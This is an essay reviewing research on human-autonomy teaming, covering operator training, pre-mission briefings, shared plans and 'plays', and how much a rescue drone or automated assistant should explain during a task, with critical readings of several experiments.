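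The largest effect was on trust. After the first and last missions, participants rated their agreement with a statement that they had trusted the pilot. Ratings stayed similar in teams with calibration training but fell in the other groups. This difference in trend had a partial eta squared of .35, so it accounted for about a third of the variation left after removing other effects. Participants also answered eight questions about the pilot's benevolence, ability and integrity, but the difference on these was smaller (.116) and not statistically significant. Training may have changed people's overall trust in the pilot without much changing what they thought of its qualities.

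Training explained about a quarter of the variation in the anticipation ratio, based on the reported test statistic. The gain in photographing targets was much smaller. Johnson and colleagues report an effect size of .07 in one test and .01 in a follow-up, and their other figures fit the lower value. They also ran these tests on individual targets, but photographs by the same team are not independent, so the gain is less certain than its p value suggests.

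Coordination training helped teams with autonomy failures, but each team met only three, so this finding depends on thirty attempts per group. It still makes sense, because when the pilot keeps misunderstanding, the team has to keep sending accurate figures until they get through, and teams with this training had learned to send figures early. Broken equipment required other responses, such as routing a message through a third person, which no group had practised.

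### Why steadier trust did not help

The result of calibration training is harder to explain. Trainees were told to be persistent, which was what the pilot's comprehension failures required, but their teams did no better. This may be because the failure they saw during practice was a late reply, which called for resending a message. They had no experience with a pilot that replied promptly but had misunderstood, or that reported a false position.

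Johnson and colleagues offer another explanation. Only the pilot could fly the aircraft, so a team that distrusted the pilot could either keep trying or give up. Trust affects the outcome more when the operator has an alternative. For example, a rescue operator who doubts her drone's report on a wooded gully can send people to look.

It is also unclear whether the trust was calibrated. People whose ratings stayed steady after they watched a pilot fail three times may have expected about that many failures, or the warning may have made them tolerant of any number. Telling these apart would require comparing trust with the pilot's reliability in particular situations, but the researchers asked for only one overall rating after each of two missions.

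Understanding, trust and performance can evidently change separately. In the surveillance game, familiarised participants adopted a better strategy sooner but did not score higher on average. Calibration training steadied trust but did not improve performance. Coordination training improved performance, but those teams ended up trusting the pilot no more than the control teams did. They had learned a habit of communication rather than new facts about the pilot's weaknesses. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) recommends teaching people before a mission how a robot decides and where it may fail, and says that better understanding raises trust and improves performance. The recommendation is reasonable, but a trainer who measured only one of the three could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

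### Teaching when the agent fails

An operator who is warned only that the agent makes mistakes cannot tell which of its reports to doubt. In *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, Talone (2019) had participants guard the perimeter of a search area in virtual reality while a robot looked for target objects inside. The robot was right 90 per cent of the time in some environments and 10 per cent in others. Some participants received minimal information about its reliability, while others learned how reliable it was and which factors affected its reliability. Williams, Fiore and Jentsch (2022) explain in *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* that certain materials in the surroundings impaired the robot's performance.

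The fully informed participants relied on the robot more when it performed well and less when it performed badly. Talone also varied how serious it would be if the robot missed an object, but this did not affect how appropriately people relied on the robot. Williams and colleagues suggest that the training gave people a shared mental model of the robot's capabilities, although it changed only the person's model.

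These participants could act on what they knew because they could see what sort of environment the robot was in and were free to reject its answer. Calibration training in Johnson's experiment offered neither advantage, which may be why it affected little besides trust. Talone's task was also easier than most real ones, because a robot that is wrong nine times in ten is simple to deal with once the operator knows when this happens. A fall in accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent would be harder to act on, because the operator would still do best to accept most of the reports unless she could check them.

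A larger, more recent experiment on onboarding, the introduction people receive before first using a system, found much weaker effects. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge fifteen computer predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous. The participants were laypeople receiving advice rather than members of a team. Before they started, one group saw no examples of the system's predictions, and three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly blurring or rotating an image could change the prediction a great deal.

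Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. Participants who learned about the blurring differed from those who had seen no examples, both in trust and in how well their trust matched the system's performance, but the differences were inconsistent across measures. Like Johnson's warning, the information did not show which particular predictions deserved doubt.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of fifteen cases a person saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how closely people's trust matched the system's performance, and the introduction added about 3 per cent. This comparison probably overstates the effect of experience. Someone who learned nothing from the cases and rated every prediction at 70 out of 100 would look well calibrated on a set where the system was right 70 per cent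 of the time, and badly calibrated on a set where it was right half the time. The cases explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction added 5.4 per cent.

They also found no evidence that calibration improved over the fifteen cases, perhaps simply because participants never learned the correct diagnoses. A trainee who hides a colleague under a tree can tell whether the drone has missed him. Only watching the drone search an empty hillside would teach her how it moves, but not how often it is right.

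### Practising in changing conditions

Knowing a failure condition helps little if the operator doesn't notice when it occurs. In *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues (2024) propose a course for soldiers who operate a drone swarm, designed around changes in the surroundings. In the first phase, trainees learn which tasks the swarm can do alone in simple, stable surroundings and which it can do when there is more to observe or things change faster. In the second phase, they see how the swarm's need for help grows or shrinks as one kind of situation turns into another. In the third phase, they plan and fly simulated missions, choose how closely to work with the swarm at each stage, and receive feedback on their choices.

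For the mountain drone, such an exercise might start on open slopes and continue into forest as the light fades. The trainee would have to decide when to stop trusting the drone's reports of "clear", and afterwards the instructor would tell her what the drone had missed. The exercise would therefore cover the failure condition, the operator's options and the correct answers together. Stensrud and colleagues have so far only proposed their course and an accompanying experimental programme, so nobody knows yet whether the course works better than a good document and an hour of flying.

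Even good training goes out of date. Rebensky and colleagues point out that developers update agents faster than people learn, and that the operator may not hear what has changed or why. Suppose an update lets the drone detect people under trees. An operator who trained on the old version will trust the drone too little and keep sending search parties to wooded gullies that it has already searched properly. Somebody has to tell her about the update before the next flight.

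## What should a pre-mission briefing settle?

A pre-mission briefing applies general knowledge about the agent to one mission's ground, weather, people and plan. For example, the operator learned in training that her drone misses people under trees. At the briefing she learns that gullies 3, 4, 8 and 9 are wooded, so she plans to send search parties to those and the drone to the rest. The briefing is also a convenient time to tell her about any software update since her last flight.

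Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, propose dividing the material between training and the briefing for a system that defends against small drones. Training would explain what the agent is for. The briefing would draw on three of Lyons's models to explain how the agent approaches the task, which algorithms it uses, and what this means in the current surroundings. The algorithms probably belong in training, though. In the surveillance game run by Bowers and colleagues, some readers needed a round or two to use such knowledge, and an operator who first hears about an algorithm at the briefing has no practice rounds left. By then she needs to know what it means for that day, such as "the camera will lose range in this afternoon's rain".

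### Reading a plan at 0:45 and 2:05

Miller illustrates the value of a plan with a reconnaissance flight. A supervisor and an autonomous aircraft share a plan in which the aircraft flies to the search area during the first hour (the ingress) and searches during the second. If the aircraft has found a target by 2:00, it spends the next hour monitoring it. Otherwise it crosses to the exit point. The table shows what the supervisor can work out at each SAT level.

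| SAT level | 0:45, no message | 2:05, no message | 2:05, "Monitoring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: what it is doing | Flying in, with about a quarter of the way left | Either monitoring a target or heading for the exit | Monitoring a target |
| 2: why | To reach the search area | Depends on whether it found a target | It found a target during the search |
| 3: what to expect | It starts searching at 1:00 | It stays until 3:00 or leaves the area | It stays until 3:00 |

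At 0:45 the supervisor can answer all three questions from the plan alone. At 2:05 the plan leaves two possibilities, and a one-word status message is enough to distinguish them. "Traversing" would mean the aircraft had found nothing and was on its way out. If the aircraft had reported a target at 1:30, the supervisor would not need a message at 2:05.

Now suppose a headwind has slowed the aircraft and it has not reported the delay. At 0:45 it is only halfway to the search area, so the supervisor is wrong about its position and about when the search will start. She is still right about its reason for flying there. By 2:05 it is probably still searching, which is neither of the two possibilities she is considering. If it had turned back because of a fault instead, she would be wrong at all three levels, and nothing would have prompted her to check.

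A status word can also mislead the supervisor, as "clear" can when a drone has scanned only part of a gully. If cloud hid half the search area, the aircraft might correctly report "Traversing" while she crosses off the ground that was hidden.

### The contents of a briefing

The plan in Miller's example needs some additions to guard against these failures. For the mountain search, the briefing might settle the following:

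| What to settle | Today's search |
|---|---|
| Intent and priorities | Find the hiker before dark; covering ground quickly matters more than saving battery |
| Branch points | If the open gullies are empty by 3:00, move to the north side |
| When the drone may act alone | It may reorder the gullies and fetch a fresh battery; it must ask before leaving the search area |
| Weaknesses in today's conditions | Gullies 3, 4, 8 and 9 are wooded; rocks will stay warm until about six |
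| Deviations to report | Any delay over five minutes; any gully skipped or only partly scanned |

The operator has to set priorities because a planner often finds several reasonable plans. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display designed at the German Aerospace Center for fighter pilots who command several drones. The pilot defines the objectives and priorities, and an automated planner proposes plans. The display compares the plans by expected success, which combines how well each one meets the objectives and how risky it is. In one example, a missile launcher unexpectedly appears near the runway of the target airfield, and the planner offers two alternatives to the original plan. The pilot can compare their routes and timings side by side.

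Ernst and colleagues' sample figures show why a single score isn't enough. A plan with 60 per cent compliance and 80 per cent risk has an expected success of 40 per cent. This matches the average of 60 and 20, where 20 is 100 minus the risk. If that is the formula, a more cautious plan with 20 per cent compliance and 40 per cent risk would also score 40. A pilot can't choose between the two until she has decided how many drones she is willing to lose, which she can consider more calmly before take-off. The researchers developed the display with fighter pilots but had not yet evaluated it with them.

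Branch points make the agent more predictable, but the operator has to remember them. Three branch points with two outcomes each can produce eight courses of action. A briefing should therefore focus on branches that are likely or would change what the people do. The operator needs to know when the drone will move to the north side if a search party is waiting there, but she can probably ignore a choice between two equally good routes to the same gully.

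The briefing should take particular care over when the agent may act alone. The system that Barber and colleagues worked on is sometimes allowed to act against a hostile drone without asking. They report that this can confuse operators who don't know when it may happen, and can affect their trust and reliance, although they give no measurements. They sort the information about permitted actions by SAT level. Level 1 lists what the system may do now, level 2 gives the rule of engagement behind each permission or prohibition, and level 3 predicts how the list will change as the hostile drone moves. A briefing can cover the rules in advance. An operator who knows that the system may jam any drone that crosses the perimeter fence can then predict from the drone's position on the map when jamming will be allowed.

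Operators may also want a say in these conditions. *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (2024) examined crews who worked with autonomous pilots and found that participants wanted to keep authority while sharing responsibility for the aircraft's health with the AI. The finding is tentative because the sample was unbalanced and the design limited comparisons between the autonomous modes. It still suggests that the operator should be able to change the conditions at the briefing, for example by requiring the drone to ask before it leaves a half-searched gully to get a new battery.

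The list of weaknesses should refer to particular places and times. Talone's participants could decide when to rely on a robot because they knew which surroundings impaired it, and a rescue operator who is told "gully 4 is wooded" can do the same. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, make a similar recommendation for clinical simulation, in which health professionals practise without risk to patients. They want a briefing before each scenario to establish the AI's role, scope and known limitations.

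Shaikh and Eppich also warn that people who work with an AI tend to keep their exchanges short and focused on the task, so nobody may think to ask for useful information the AI has. A briefing could prevent this by covering information the agent has but won't report unless asked. For example, the rescue drone might record when it scanned each part of a gully, which matters if the hiker could have walked into an area after the drone left. Shaikh and Eppich argue for such briefings but give no data on whether they work. Simulation instructors also have to leave something for the clinicians to discover, and a briefing that revealed which recommendation would be wrong would spoil an exercise in noticing errors.

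The reporting threshold depends on what the operator would do with the information. A five-minute delay matters if a search party is waiting for the drone to clear the slope above it, but otherwise it may not matter. An agreed check-in time is also useful, because the operator then knows when silence should worry her.

### Plays as a shared vocabulary

Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman borrowed the idea of "plays" from team sports, where a play is a plan the team has learned by name, so the captain can call it in a word or two. With a machine, a play is a task with a goal, a set of steps and default settings. The operator calls the play, changes any settings that matter to her, and leaves the rest to the agent.

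Suppose the rescue service defines a play called "sweep", in which the drone starts at the top of a gully, works down it at 60 metres, drops lower over any warm shape, and reports how much of the ground it scanned. The operator can then say "Sweep 6 from the bottom" to give a full set of instructions with one change to the play. Replies become shorter too. If the drone reports "Sweep 6, halfway", the operator knows where it is, how it is searching and what it will do next. This follows Miller's argument in *Delegation and transparency* that what a person has delegated should determine what the machine needs to communicate.

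People seem to find this level of control natural. In the surveillance game, all three groups spent more than 70 per cent of the time in a mode where the participant chose the area and type of search and the agent found its own route. Seven of the 60 participants so preferred steering the agent from point to point that they neglected their own aircraft. They often became overwhelmed or took heavy damage, and some failed the round. Some other participants never sent the agent a command. But Bowers and colleagues found no significant effect of the level of control on scores overall, so the game is not evidence that delegating in this way improves results.

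A play's short name is convenient, but it doesn't show the settings. If an update raises the default height of a sweep from 60 to 90 metres, the operator will give the same command and get a less thorough search. The briefing should therefore mention changes to any play the team expects to use. Another risk is that a busy operator may call a play that almost fits when the situation needs a new instruction.

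The REFLECT project proposed using plays, and plans built from them, as a common structure for planning, execution and debriefing. According to its abstract on Inknowvation, a site that lists US research awards to small companies, the developers had already begun building ways to explain why an automated planner chose its plan. The operator would presumably see the same play in the plan, the agent's reports and the review, so she would not have to translate between them. The abstract lists these benefits as goals to demonstrate.

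### Experiments on preparing for a plan

In a Mars-landing experiment, Srivastava and colleagues compared groups that learned about the conditions before judging an automated planner's proposals with groups that went straight to the proposals. Each of the two phases had 90 participants, and each participant judged ten landing plans.

In the phase where the computer's advice was always right, participants who had not seen the conditions made the same judgment as the computer about 60 to 85 per cent of the time before seeing its advice, compared with 80 to 95 per cent for those who had seen the conditions. After they saw the advice, agreement averaged about 90 per cent in every group. People who knew the conditions made better initial judgments, but this hardly changed the final decisions when the advice was always right.

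In the other phase, the computer was wrong in four cases out of ten. Participants who were more aware of the conditions were less likely to end up agreeing with its wrong advice (p = .0006), though they still did so about 40 per cent of the time. They also reported more effort and mental demand. Their ratings of the computer's capabilities did not differ reliably from those of the other participants, so the information changed how they responded to particular recommendations more than it changed their general trust.

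Part of the gain may have come from having a reliable verdict on the conditions as well as the raw information. Participants who saw the conditions also had to judge whether they were safe for a landing, and then learned the computer's answer to the same question. That answer was always correct, even in the phase where the computer's advice on the landing was often wrong. The experiment also had no time limit, and participants used what they had learned almost immediately. A rescue operator, by contrast, may have to remember the warning about gully 4 for two hours while she deals with an injury on another slope.

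Srivastava and colleagues also asked some participants to rate each of six charts about the landing plan as good, bad or "maybe". These participants tended to report more mental demand and frustration, and the exercise did not reliably change how often they agreed with the computer. This modestly supports spending a briefing on the day's conditions instead of going through every figure in the plan.

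Most of the evidence for planning together comes from human-only teams. The review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) summarises an experiment in which undergraduates worked in a surveillance and defence simulation. Planning improved their shared mental models, their communication and their performance under high workload. Teammates with more similar mental models better anticipated what information the others needed and made fewer errors. Georgia Tech's TOPHAT project studies transparency and operator performance in intelligent mission planning. Its public summary includes in a shared mental model both who can do a task and who is responsible for checking it, but gives no results.

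The advice about branch points, reporting thresholds and joint planning is therefore largely extrapolated from human teams, with support from Miller's reasoning. The advice about weaknesses and current conditions has more direct support from experiments with automated advisers and robots. Findings from human teams may not carry over, because two people who plan together both learn from the discussion, while a drone's planner may accept a new constraint and produce a new route without the operator learning how it chooses routes. She can find out more by asking for alternatives. If the planner drops gully 7 as soon as she asks for a larger battery reserve, she learns something about its priorities that she can use later in the day.

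### When the plan goes stale

One objection to briefing operators on the plan is that it will be out of date soon after take-off. The weather changes, a search party takes a wrong turn, or somebody finds the hiker's rucksack on the far side of the mountain. Time spent on the original plan then seems wasted, and an operator who remembers it well may be worse off than one who never learned it.

Miller replies that even a broken plan makes it easier to explain what has changed. Suppose the reconnaissance aircraft develops a fuel leak while it is monitoring a target. It needs to report only "Fuel leak, returning". The supervisor already knows that it found a target, roughly where it is and how far it has to fly home, and can work out that the rest of the hour's monitoring will not happen. Without the shared plan, the aircraft would have to report most of this while she was also trying to arrange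 a replacement.

A briefing might shorten the drone's reports during the flight. As a rough example, suppose that a flight has six stages and the drone needs 20 words at each stage to report its action, its reason and what comes next, or 120 words in total. If the operator already knows the plan and two stages change, the drone might need six words for each change and one word to confirm each of the other four stages, or 16 words in total. The briefing itself may take several hundred words, but the operator hears them when she has time to listen and ask questions.

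The briefing helps less as changes to the plan accumulate. "Gully 7 before gully 6" is a short message because the rest of the plan still holds. After five or six such messages, the operator has to work out the current plan from the original and all the corrections, and she may miss one. If the rucksack turns up on the far side of the mountain, the morning's plan will hardly help her predict what the drone will do. It would be safer to have the drone hover for a minute while she agrees a new plan with the search parties and enters it on the tablet.

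## What still has to be shown while the task is running?

During the flight, the drone still has to report its current state, its departures from the plan, its uncertainty, and any decision it needs from the operator. However good the briefing was, she cannot know from it that the drone is now over gully 6, that a headwind has put it ten minutes behind, or that it has detected something warm under a ledge and can't determine whether it is a person. She also cannot answer a question in advance if nobody foresaw it.

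Requests for a decision interrupt her the most, so they should include what the drone will do if she doesn't answer. Suppose the tablet shows "Battery 30 per cent, gully 7 half done. Returning in one minute unless you object" while she is on the radio with a search party. She can finish her call, and at worst the second half of the gully has to wait. If the message were "Continue or return?", the drone would hover and use up its battery until she looked at the tablet.

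It is less clear how much of the drone's reasoning should accompany these reports. Miller expected explanations during the task to use up the attention that the agent was supposed to free. Most experiments compared screens that showed more information with screens that showed less, and their results give his expectation limited support. But few kept participants busy enough to test it.

### Catching the agent's mistakes

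In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to carry out missions with several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions and saw a different amount of information about the agent in each block. The agent was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

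An experimenter can tell good judgment from a general tendency to trust or doubt when the agent is wrong this often. The table shows how three imaginary participants would do on average if they had to accept or reject the first-choice plan.

| Participant | Right plans accepted, out of 5 | Wrong plans rejected, out of 3 | Correct decisions, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 5 | 0 | 5 |
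| Rejects three plans at random | 3.1 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Recognises each wrong plan | 5 | 3 | 8 |

A participant who always trusts the agent scores five out of eight, and one who doubts it at random does worse. To do better, a participant has to know which plans to doubt.

In a study by Mercado and colleagues, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found it more usable when they had more information about it. They took no longer to respond, and their workload did not increase on either their own ratings or objective measures. Mercado and colleagues note that earlier research had found similar benefits but also heavier workload and slower responses, so the evidence on workload and response time is mixed.

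The agent in this experiment made mistakes that its reasons can expose. For example, the drone might propose gully 5 next, giving the reason "nearest one left", just after a search party has radioed that they heard a whistle near gully 8. The operator can tell from this reason that the drone did not take the whistle into account. With only the proposal, she might assume that it had. Reasons would help her much less if the drone had misread its own camera, because she would have nothing to check them against.

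The experiment also doesn't show when the operator needs the information. It compared different amounts of information during the task, but did not compare this with giving the information beforehand. An operator who learned in training that the drone cannot hear the radio would suspect that it had ignored the whistle, even without a message. The other display experiments in this section have the same limitation. They can show that a piece of information is useful or that it burdens the screen, but not that the screen is the best place for it.

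### When extra information makes people check less

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that showing operators an agent's reasons on the screen sometimes prevents complacency, which means accepting the agent's advice without checking it properly. In two experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory, participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while also looking for targets. When something threatened the convoy's route, an agent suggested another, and the participant decided whether to take it. Wright and colleagues varied how much of the agent's reasoning the participants saw.

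In the first experiment, participants had information about the current route but not the alternative. Access to the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. When Wright and colleagues added ambiguous information, complacency increased again, performance fell, and trust matched the agent's reliability less well.

A message from the drone could be ambiguous in a similar way. "Skipping gully 5, rockfall" gives the operator a reason she can check with the search party below. "Skipping gully 5, rockfall, report from 13:20" is more complete, but if it is now 14:10, she can't tell whether the rockfall has stopped or nobody has been back to look. She could find out if she had time, but if she is busy, she may well decide that the drone has probably allowed for the age of the report and leave the decision to it. That would explain the finding, although the experiment doesn't establish what people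 were thinking.

This complicates the SAT model's advice to display uncertainty, because the operator also has to know what to do with the figure. The message "One chance in three of missing a person under the trees" is useful if the team agreed at the briefing to send people into any gully where that chance is above one in five. Without such a rule, she also has to work out how to respond to it.

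Participants in the second experiment had information about both routes, and the agent's reasoning had little effect on their complacency. Individual differences seemed to matter more. Wright and colleagues suggest that more information about the surroundings may offset some of the harm done by confusing explanations. Knowing the landing conditions helped people in a similar way in Srivastava's Mars experiment. In both experiments, participants needed something to check the advice against. The agent's reasons can serve that purpose when the operator has nothing else, but a map showing the rockfall might work just as well.

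### Were the participants busy?

Several experiments found that transparency has no effect on workload, but this is weak evidence if the participants had plenty of attention to spare. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested 45 students in three groups. The students watched a display of a simulated ground robot that accompanied an infantry squad, and answered questions about what the robot was doing. The first group saw only the robot's current status. The second also saw the features of the terrain that helped or hindered it, which served as its reasoning. The third saw all of this plus the robot's projected status and the uncertainty of the projection.

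Boyce and colleagues predicted that more information would increase workload, but they found no difference in workload between the groups, in ratings or on a questionnaire. The groups also did similarly well on questions about the situation. Of the three groups, only the one that saw status and reasoning had a rise in trust.

The task was hardly demanding, though, and the experimenters kept a camera on each participant in case they fell asleep. Someone with so little to do can read two extra lines on a display without neglecting anything else, unlike an operator who has a casualty on one slope and a lost search party on another.

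*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, an online study from 2022, found that people understood a self-driving car's situation much better with an explanation than without one, but it made no significant difference which of the three levels of situation awareness the explanation addressed. The study mentions two possible reasons for this. The scenarios lasted only 30 to 45 seconds, and the participants had nothing else to do, so they could watch the road the whole time. A simple explanation may well be all that such a passenger needs, or the task may have been too easy to show what fuller explanations add.

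A measure can also be too coarse to pick up a short burst of work. Suppose an operator's workload is normally 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and each of four explanations raises it to 8 for 15 seconds. Her average over ten minutes rises only to 5.3, and a questionnaire at the end would probably miss the increase. But she could miss a search party's call during one of those 15-second periods. Miller complained that the early experiments rarely measured workload when people were overloaded, and that is still true of much of this work.

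A better test would give people several urgent tasks, measure their effort repeatedly, and record what they miss while they read.

### Four tasks at once

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. Their participants were 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flying hours. Each pilot did four tasks at once on a computer: switching off warning lights within five seconds, holding a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, pumping fuel between tanks, and retuning a radio on hearing the right callsign. An automated assistant could take over any of the four tasks, with a target score of about 80 per cent. It estimated the pilot's workload from the combination of tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above a threshold, it picked the task whose removal would help most.

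The pilots flew four ten-minute sessions. In two, a panel displayed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the assistant would act, and let the pilot adjust some of the assistant's rules. The other two had no panel. Vogl and colleagues also varied who made the decision. In one session of each pair, the assistant took tasks away and gave them back by itself. In the other, it only made suggestions by turning a switch red or green, and the pilot could ignore them.

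The researchers measured workload with a questionnaire after each session, a rating every 30 seconds, heart activity, and pupil width, which increases with mental effort. They also froze the simulation at intervals to question participants about it. For example, participants might have to say which tasks the assistant had recently performed (comprehension) or how many seconds remained until the next workload rating (projection).

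According to Vogl and colleagues' summary, the panel increased workload, made the pilots worse at multitasking and at watching the lights, and left them with a poorer idea of what would happen next. They recommend hiding such information by default and providing it in training, in rehearsal or on demand. But most of the averages in their report point the other way, so this study of experienced pilots under pressure supports Miller less strongly than it appears to.

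| Average result | No panel, assistant decides | No panel, pilot decides | Panel, assistant decides | Panel, pilot decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload rating, 1 to 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Widening of the pupil | 10.0% | 8.5% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
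| Comprehension questions, out of 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection questions, out of 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

With the panel, the pilots did clearly better on multitasking, the warning lights and the projection questions. The panel made no reliable difference to the questionnaire, the ratings, or the heart and pupil measures.

The contradiction seems to come from the signs of the scores. Vogl and colleagues reversed the multitasking and warning-light scores before the analysis so that a higher number would always mean more workload. The sessions without the panel have the higher numbers, and the summary apparently presents these as the better results. Vogl and colleagues also took the higher combined score in the sessions without the panel to mean better projection, but projection had a negative weight in that score, so a high value goes with worse projection. Unless the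 table of averages is wrong, the main conclusion about workload is backwards, or at least unsupported.

However, when the assistant moved tasks around by itself, pilots with the panel answered fewer comprehension questions correctly than those without it (0.57 against 0.70). When the pilots decided, the panel made little difference (0.82 against 0.85). Pilots with the panel also looked back at the joystick and fuel tasks less often, though their scores on those tasks were not reliably lower. The panel seemed to draw some of their gaze away from other parts of the screen without making them feel busier. For the rescue operator, the equivalent would be knowing a great deal about the drone's next move and a little less about what the search parties have been doing.

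This experiment gives Miller's premise less support than its summary suggests, but it doesn't refute the premise. Twenty-four pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect on workload. The panel also combined information with some control over the assistant's rules, and either could have helped. It displayed a graph and some thresholds, which a pilot can take in at a glance, whereas Miller was thinking of an agent that explains each decision as it makes it. Sentences explaining why the drone skipped gully 5 could well take more attention than a line approaching a threshold.

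The effect of who decides is easier to interpret. Pilots understood the situation better when the assistant asked first than when it acted on its own (0.85 against 0.70 without the panel, and 0.82 against 0.57 with it). The extra decisions did not appear to add to their workload. Part of the gain probably comes from pilots remembering what they decided, since someone who has just pressed the switch for the fuel task knows that the assistant is handling it. If so, asking the operator to confirm a change also informs her of it, and the drone need not report separately that it has left gully 6 if she has just agreed that it should.

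Vogl and colleagues also concluded that pilots trusted the assistant more when they could decide. They based this mainly on pilots spending less time watching the tasks it was performing. The panel had no reliable effect on trust. Less watching is only an improvement if the assistant is reliable enough to be left alone, and this one was designed to make mistakes. A pilot who never looked at the automated tasks would have scored highest on this measure of trust, even though the assistant's target score on them was only about 80 per cent. Vogl and colleagues accept that an automated system sometimes has to act without asking, for example to avoid a collision, and recommend that it then give a clear justification and let the pilot quickly take back control.

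### Reporting only what has changed

A drone can reduce the operator's reading by leaving out anything that follows from the plan. This depends on the briefing and on the drone detecting when something has changed. A drone that has lost ten minutes to a headwind can detect the delay by comparing the clock with its schedule. But a drone with a faulty position sensor may be over gully 5 while its software places it over gully 4, and it will report no deviation.

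For this reason, the operator should have some information that doesn't depend on the drone's judgment. A live picture from the camera takes up space on the tablet, but she doesn't have to read it, and she may notice that the stream through gully 4 is missing. The time of the last contact is also useful, because without it she cannot tell a drone that has nothing to report from one that has lost its link.

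The amount of explanation could also vary with the difficulty of the case. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* studied people who diagnosed spacecraft faults with help from an AI agent. When the right diagnosis was uncertain, their performance fell, along with their trust, their reliance on the agent and their confidence. The most detailed explanations were particularly good at improving performance in these cases. A drone could, for example, report an empty meadow as "clear" and give a fuller account when it finds a warm shape that might be a sheep.

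However, someone has to determine which cases are uncertain. Researchers do this in an experiment, but in the mountains the drone's software would have to, and it would send its shortest messages whenever it was confident, even if it was wrong. If the camera misses people under trees without the software detecting a problem, a wooded gully will look as clear as the meadow. The designer can avoid this by having the drone send the longer message under known conditions such as tree cover, as well as when its confidence is low, so that every report on gullies 3, 4, 8 and 9 includes the word "trees".

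### Explanations on demand

Another option is to show the reasons only when the operator asks for them. She sees "Skipping gully 5" and can tap the message to read why when she has time. Vogl and colleagues recommend this for pilots but did not test it. Their panel was either on the screen for the whole session or absent, so the recommendation depends on the claim that a permanent panel is harmful, which their figures mostly contradict.

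Giving information on request is still worth trying. In the convoy experiment, ambiguous information was worse than none, and an operator who has asked a question is better prepared for a complicated answer. Requests would also leave a record, which could be used to improve the briefing. If operators ask on every flight why the drone is avoiding the ridge, the briefing should explain that the airspace there is closed.

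This approach relies on people asking for an explanation, but they ask only when they suspect something, and an operator who has misunderstood "clear" has no reason to. The message itself must therefore include anything that would change her decision, such as the share of the gully scanned. The explanation available on request can contain the rest, such as the drone's route, its altitude and how it ranked the gullies.

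Delay is another drawback of explanations that the operator has to open. If the drone turns towards a search party's position and drops to ten metres, she needs the reason immediately, and finding and opening the right message takes seconds longer than reading a reason already on the screen.

### Using sound

Sound can reach an operator who is looking elsewhere. Psychologists who study divided attention have long argued that people draw on partly separate capacities for seeing and hearing, so a spoken report should interfere less with reading a map than a written one does. In the simulator that Vogl and colleagues used, the pilot heard static when the assistant tuned the radio to the wrong channel. The pilot could tell from the static that something was wrong, and roughly what, without an explanation.

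Static worked in all four sessions, so even the sessions without the panel were partly transparent. The pilots could hear some of the assistant's errors and, when they were free to decide, could see which task it proposed to take over. The comparison was therefore between brief signals alone and brief signals plus a panel. Since the pilots coped reasonably well with the signals alone, such signals may be a sensible minimum for a busy operator.

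Speech suits the rescue operator less well because she spends much of the day on the radio. A talking drone would make it harder for her to hear the search parties and, worse, to follow what they are telling her. A short tone avoids most of this problem. One tone could signal a departure from the plan and another a request for a decision, with the details on the tablet. She would have to learn the tones in training, and there could be only a few. If the drone sounded a tone for every finished gully, she would soon start ignoring all the tones.

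### Letting the operator turn it down

The amount of information an operator wants varies from person to person and over the course of a search. A newcomer may want to see all of the drone's reasons on a quiet morning, but only deviations in the afternoon, when two parties are on the move. Adaptable transparency lets her set the amount herself, while adaptive transparency has the system change it according to how busy it estimates her to be.

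Adaptive transparency would save her from changing the setting herself, but it requires a good estimate of her workload. Vogl and colleagues, who want such systems eventually, describe signals from the heart, eyes and brain as noisy and different for every person. They had written the scenario for their own experiment, so they could instead calculate workload from a table of 192 task combinations, but nobody has such a table for a mountain rescue. An adaptive display might also remove the drone's reasons when she most needs them, because the busiest moments are often those when the plan is failing.

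A control that the operator sets herself is simpler, and she knows what she has switched off. But the people who most need the information may be the first to do without it. After six correct reports in a row, an operator who has begun to trust the drone too much will find its reasons tedious and set the display to show fewer of them. In the first convoy experiment, participants who saw the agent's reasoning were less likely to accept its advice uncritically, which suggests that she would then be more likely to accept the drone's reports without checking them. She would have removed the information most likely to show her that she trusted the drone too much, and each unchecked report would seem to confirm that she had been right to remove it.

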